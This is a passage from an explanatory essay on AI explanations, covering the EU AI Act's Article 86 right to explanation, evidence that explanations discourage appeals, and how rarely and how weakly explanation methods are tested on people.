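Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers people who face a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

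The new right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may add little in practice to the GDPR. But the GDPR right that CK used covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 86 has no such condition. It could therefore help Ruth if her loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the network's score.

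When she could use it is unclear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the main rules for systems like the lender's to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that provisions the amendment didn't postpone apply from August 2026.

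On that reading, Article 86 is already in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption seems to include Article 86, so a lender that keeps its old network might owe Ruth nothing under the Act even in 2028. Courts may disagree, and the GDPR right applies in the meantime to decisions it covers.

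Article 86 doesn't mention recourse. The housing agency could explain what its AI system did and name the family's assets as a main element of the decision, without saying what the family would have to change. It is less certain that the agency could leave out the home, which was enough for a refusal by itself. A regulator could settle this by requiring explanations to include every reason that would have led to refusal, or at least a statement that there are others.

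### When an explanation discourages an appeal

A right to contest decisions is useful only if people with good grounds use it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

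| Average rating out of 7 | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release presents this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. That view has some merit, because people often judge a decision by whether it went their way. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought an AI's decision was fair. Some people who lose in court would presumably appeal against a sound ruling, and a good explanation could save them the expense.

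But an explanation could also discourage people from appealing against a mistake. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them because of an error, and an explanation reduces the number of appeals from 50 to 40. The explanation has worked well if those ten people all had sound rulings against them, but it has done serious harm if they were all victims of an error. The average intention to appeal would fall in both cases. The press release reports no comparison between right and wrong rulings, so we can't tell from its figures whether the explanations helped or harmed people.

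Worryingly, a description of how the AI worked lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of its recommendation did. A general description gives people little help in judging whether the ruling in their own case was right, so they were probably responding to something else. In the study, feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

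*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which surveys theories of fair procedure, finds that letting people contest a ruling is valuable both because it helps correct errors and because it respects their dignity. The Dublin study is evidence that explanations can make people feel respected. But an explanation could do that while hiding the error someone needs to find, which would make it harder to correct the error on appeal.

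Researchers could separate these effects by planting errors in some of the rulings. A good explanation would reduce appeals against the sound rulings without reducing appeals against the faulty ones. Evidence from real cases is scarcer still. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

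## How explanation methods are tested, and how seldom on people

Evidence about real people is scarce in research as well as in courts. Researchers publish most new explanation methods without testing them on anyone, and many of the tests they do run are easy to pass.

### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme.

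| Level | Their name for it | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | Application-grounded | Have loan officers decide real applications with and without the explanation |
| People, simplified task | Human-grounded | Show members of the public invented applications and ask them to predict the network's scores |
| No people | Functionally grounded | Count the features in each explanation, or hide those features from the network and see whether the score changes |

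The first level gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the explanation achieves its purpose. It is also slow and expensive. The lender would have to follow applicants for months to find out whether its advice gets them loans.

Simplified tasks are cheaper, and they suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best in a hurry. Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are most appropriate once studies with people have shown that a type of explanation works, but they also accept them for methods at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. They say the test should match the claim. Counting rules is enough if a researcher claims only to produce shorter lists of rules, but a researcher who claims a method helps doctors should test its explanations with doctors.

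Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collect several arguments besides cost for testing explanation methods without people. People tend to favour simple explanations that fit their expectations, so their ratings could penalise a method that describes the network more faithfully. And when an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether the method has failed or the model actually reasons strangely. A researcher can check the method on a readable model whose reasoning is already known.

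Such tests therefore measure faithfulness well, but they can't show what a reader will conclude or do. Researchers don't always use them, either. Nauta and colleagues found 73 papers that measured only one property of their explanations, often agreement with what people already knew or believed.

### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would have to change to produce a different one.

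A high score means little until researchers subtract what people could have predicted without help:

gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict about 90% of its outputs by giving the right answers and ignoring the explanations. An explanation can also reveal the output. Anyone who reads "your high card use counted against you too heavily for approval" can predict a refusal without understanding the model.

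Even a real gain in predicting a model's outputs doesn't show that people can tell when the model is wrong. A loan officer who could predict every refusal might still be unable to tell which ones were mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who saw a simple model's weights predicted its outputs better but were worse at correcting its large errors. Simulation tests also require people to study the explanation, which a busy loan officer may not do.

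The choice of participants can also affect the results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested a language model's explanations of its own answers on 28 student volunteers. Eighteen of them said they were very familiar with language models and used them often, so they may have been better than most people at predicting a model's behavior.

### Counting the papers that test people

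In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often researchers test explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the last decade, of which 253 contained terms that suggested human testing. They excluded 16 as off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 reported testing explanations on people and 109 did not. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original total.

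The true share is probably higher, because the filter searched only titles and abstracts and would miss a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The filter also looked for particular combinations of words, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Its list included "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" unless one of the listed combinations also appeared. Nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the filter left out, and the 0.7% figure treats all of them as untested.

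Suh and colleagues answer that even if their search missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. The illustration is fair, but their method does not limit the error to a factor of ten.

Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves and reached a figure about thirty times that of Suh and colleagues. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, 22% included a test on people, and another 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. The share with user tests stayed at around 20% each year, while other kinds of measurement became slightly more common. Fewer than a quarter of the user tests involved experts in the relevant field, which comes to about 5% of all the papers.

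One count covers leading conferences, which are selective, while the larger search included preprints and papers that only applied an existing method. The share for the whole field could be anywhere between the two figures, but even by the higher figure, nearly four in five papers did not test explanations on people.

Knowing that explanation methods are seldom tested on people doesn't seem to solve the problem. Eleven of the 253 papers cited the 2017 "inmates running the asylum" paper, which had criticized this lack of testing, and five of those eleven had not tested their methods on people.

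### Tests that are hard to fail

Suh and colleagues also describe weak designs among the 128 papers that did test people. Many asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists. Papers often left out whether participants knew the researchers, who might have hoped for a favourable answer.

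Good studies can still be hard to compare. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and sorted their measures into six groups. They found no agreed definition of explainability, so two studies can both report success after measuring different things.

The result of a user study can depend on what it measures. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI: A Survey of User Studies for Model Explanations* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2023) examined 97 papers. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested their understanding. A developer could therefore get a good result by asking only how people felt.

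### When the easier test picks the wrong method

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared an easy test with a realistic one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

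In the easy test, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the realistic test, other participants judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them also saw the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| People who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
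| **Judging the meals** | | |
| People who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The simulation scores didn't distinguish between the two explanations. People doing the realistic task rated the list of ingredients higher, even though it left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People doing the easy task rated the other explanation higher. It happened to be better for catching mistakes, but their ratings didn't predict which explanation people would prefer in use.

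Buçinca and colleagues suspect the cause was mental effort. People found the ingredients harder to think through. When they had to predict the AI's answer, they couldn't avoid that effort, so they preferred the easier explanation. When they judged the meals, they could skip the reasoning and accept the AI's answer.

The participants were members of the public making quick judgements about food, and their preferences were far from unanimous. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

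Asking people to think aloud during a study can also change its result. Buçinca and colleagues had eleven people do this while judging the meals. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as had the people who predicted the AI's answers. Talking about the explanations had probably made them pay more attention.

Recourse has its own misleading measures. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose judging advice by the average, across applicants, of

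whether the person follows it × how much they benefit if they do

Suppose 80 out of 100 loan applicants would follow a piece of easy advice, but only 8 of them would then get a loan. Only 30 might follow harder advice, but 18 of them would get a loan. Researchers who chose between the two by surveying how willing people are to follow each would pick the easy advice, and so might a program that selects the advice requiring the fewest changes from applicants.

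### Language models as participants

Researchers could use language models as study participants when testing people is too slow. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the choice of model and with whether it had access to its earlier answers.

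Kenny and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with 14 newer models and adapted versions of five published studies. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| What the original study tested | Explanations compared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How interested people were in a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
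| How well people learned to make predictions themselves | 3 | 0.71 |
| How well people decided with an AI's help | 3 | 0.67 |
| How much health workers improved a model | 3 | 0.57 |
| How willing people were to follow advice after a refused loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average of 0.65 is less impressive than it looks. The formula for the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

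where n is the number of explanations and d is the difference between an explanation's places in the two rankings. With three explanations and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Three of the six possible orders score at least 0.5, so a random order would do so half the time. In the study of decisions, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring explanations, possibly the best two. The averages are still better than chance, which would give 0. In the study of health workers, two recent Claude models scored −0.5.

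The loan figure measures whether the models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, not how closely they agreed with people's rankings. People in the original study showed this tendency only moderately, so a model with a higher score isn't necessarily more like them.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. Let μᵢ be people's true average result with explanation i, and εᵢ the error in the simulated result. Two explanations are sure to stay in the right order if

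|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In the study of learning, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations. If a simulation overestimates both scores by 10 points, counterfactuals still rank first. If it overestimates the first by 10 and the second by 13, the scores become 73.6% and 74.4%, and causal explanations wrongly rank first. Researchers can't check whether the errors are similar enough to preserve the order without measuring how people perform, which the simulation was meant to avoid. Simulations should therefore be more reliable for comparing very different explanations than for choosing between two versions of the same chart.

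Language models can also be too capable to stand in for people. In a text version of the decision study, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only a little. Kenny and colleagues left that version out of their main results. Simulations might also miss the effect that Buçinca and colleagues found, because people skip explanations to save effort and a language model may not.

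*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common pattern called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in some existing studies and then use it to simulate people in new ones. The match may not carry over to the new studies. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

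Like Kenny and colleagues, *ConSim* (2025) proposes simulation as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, not as a replacement for those tests. It used language models to predict a classifier's outputs from explanations. In a more modest use, *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds, and researchers read their reasoning to find survey questions that people might misunderstand. This seems the safest use, because a researcher can reread a suspect question and judge whether it is unclear.

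### Judging research by what people can do with it

A successful test on people still doesn't show that anyone will use the method. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks a standard for practical success, not new methods. They call research actionable if its findings about a model inform or guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not have made otherwise.

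They judge such work on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how much evidence the researchers have that it works. Suppose a developer discovers that the lender's network penalises people like Ruth who put all their spending on one card. "This could make lending fairer" is neither concrete nor validated. "Retrain the network with a record of whether applicants clear their card each month" is concrete. To validate it, the lender would have to make the change and show that it could approve more of these applicants without more defaults. Under a strict reading of the definition, the developer would also need to show that a simple list of the network's mistakes wouldn't have led to the same change.

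Orgad and colleagues blame incentives first. Researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Most of machine learning has shared benchmarks that a new method must beat, but interpretability has few. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence, but the share could well be higher elsewhere, because these researchers had chosen a workshop on this subject.

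Many studies test interpretability methods on small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word. Researchers often compare their method only with other interpretability methods, although in one benchmark, changing the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than these methods did. Few people outside the field have the expertise to use the tools. Most tools also need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private for the powerful models that worry safety researchers most.

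This standard wouldn't necessarily help Ruth. A method that lets developers edit a model can be highly actionable even if no applicant sees an explanation. Orgad and colleagues have separate criteria for explanations meant for users, including whether people make better or faster decisions with them. Showing that a method meets these criteria usually requires testing it on people, which most papers don't do.

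### Research for curiosity and tools for specialists

The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which findings will be useful. David Bau makes this case in his 2025 essay *In defense of curiosity*, which Orgad and colleagues cite, and some of their own examples support it. In 2021, researchers described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory for facts. They recommended no action, but others later used the idea to edit what models had learned. Research on how transformers pick up patterns from their prompts influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model.

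These successes were picked out afterwards, so they don't show how many exploratory findings led nowhere. Still, a reviewer who required an immediate use might have rejected the 2021 work. Orgad and colleagues say they don't want such a requirement, only for researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible. That seems a sensible compromise, although a criterion meant as guidance could easily become a condition for publication if reviewers started scoring papers on it.

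Some methods also don't need to suit the public. Suh and colleagues accept that a broad test on people is probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover how something works, because experts in the subject can check the discovery directly. A developer's circuit diagram doesn't have to make sense to Ruth either.

Explanation methods have to work for developers, and researchers can check this with planted faults, as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition in which researchers planted backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's output) in image classifiers. People using the best tools identified 49% of the backdoors, significantly more than with attribution methods based on existing images. Such tests are much quicker than waiting for real faults to appear because the answers are already known, but a tool that finds planted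 faults may still miss real ones.
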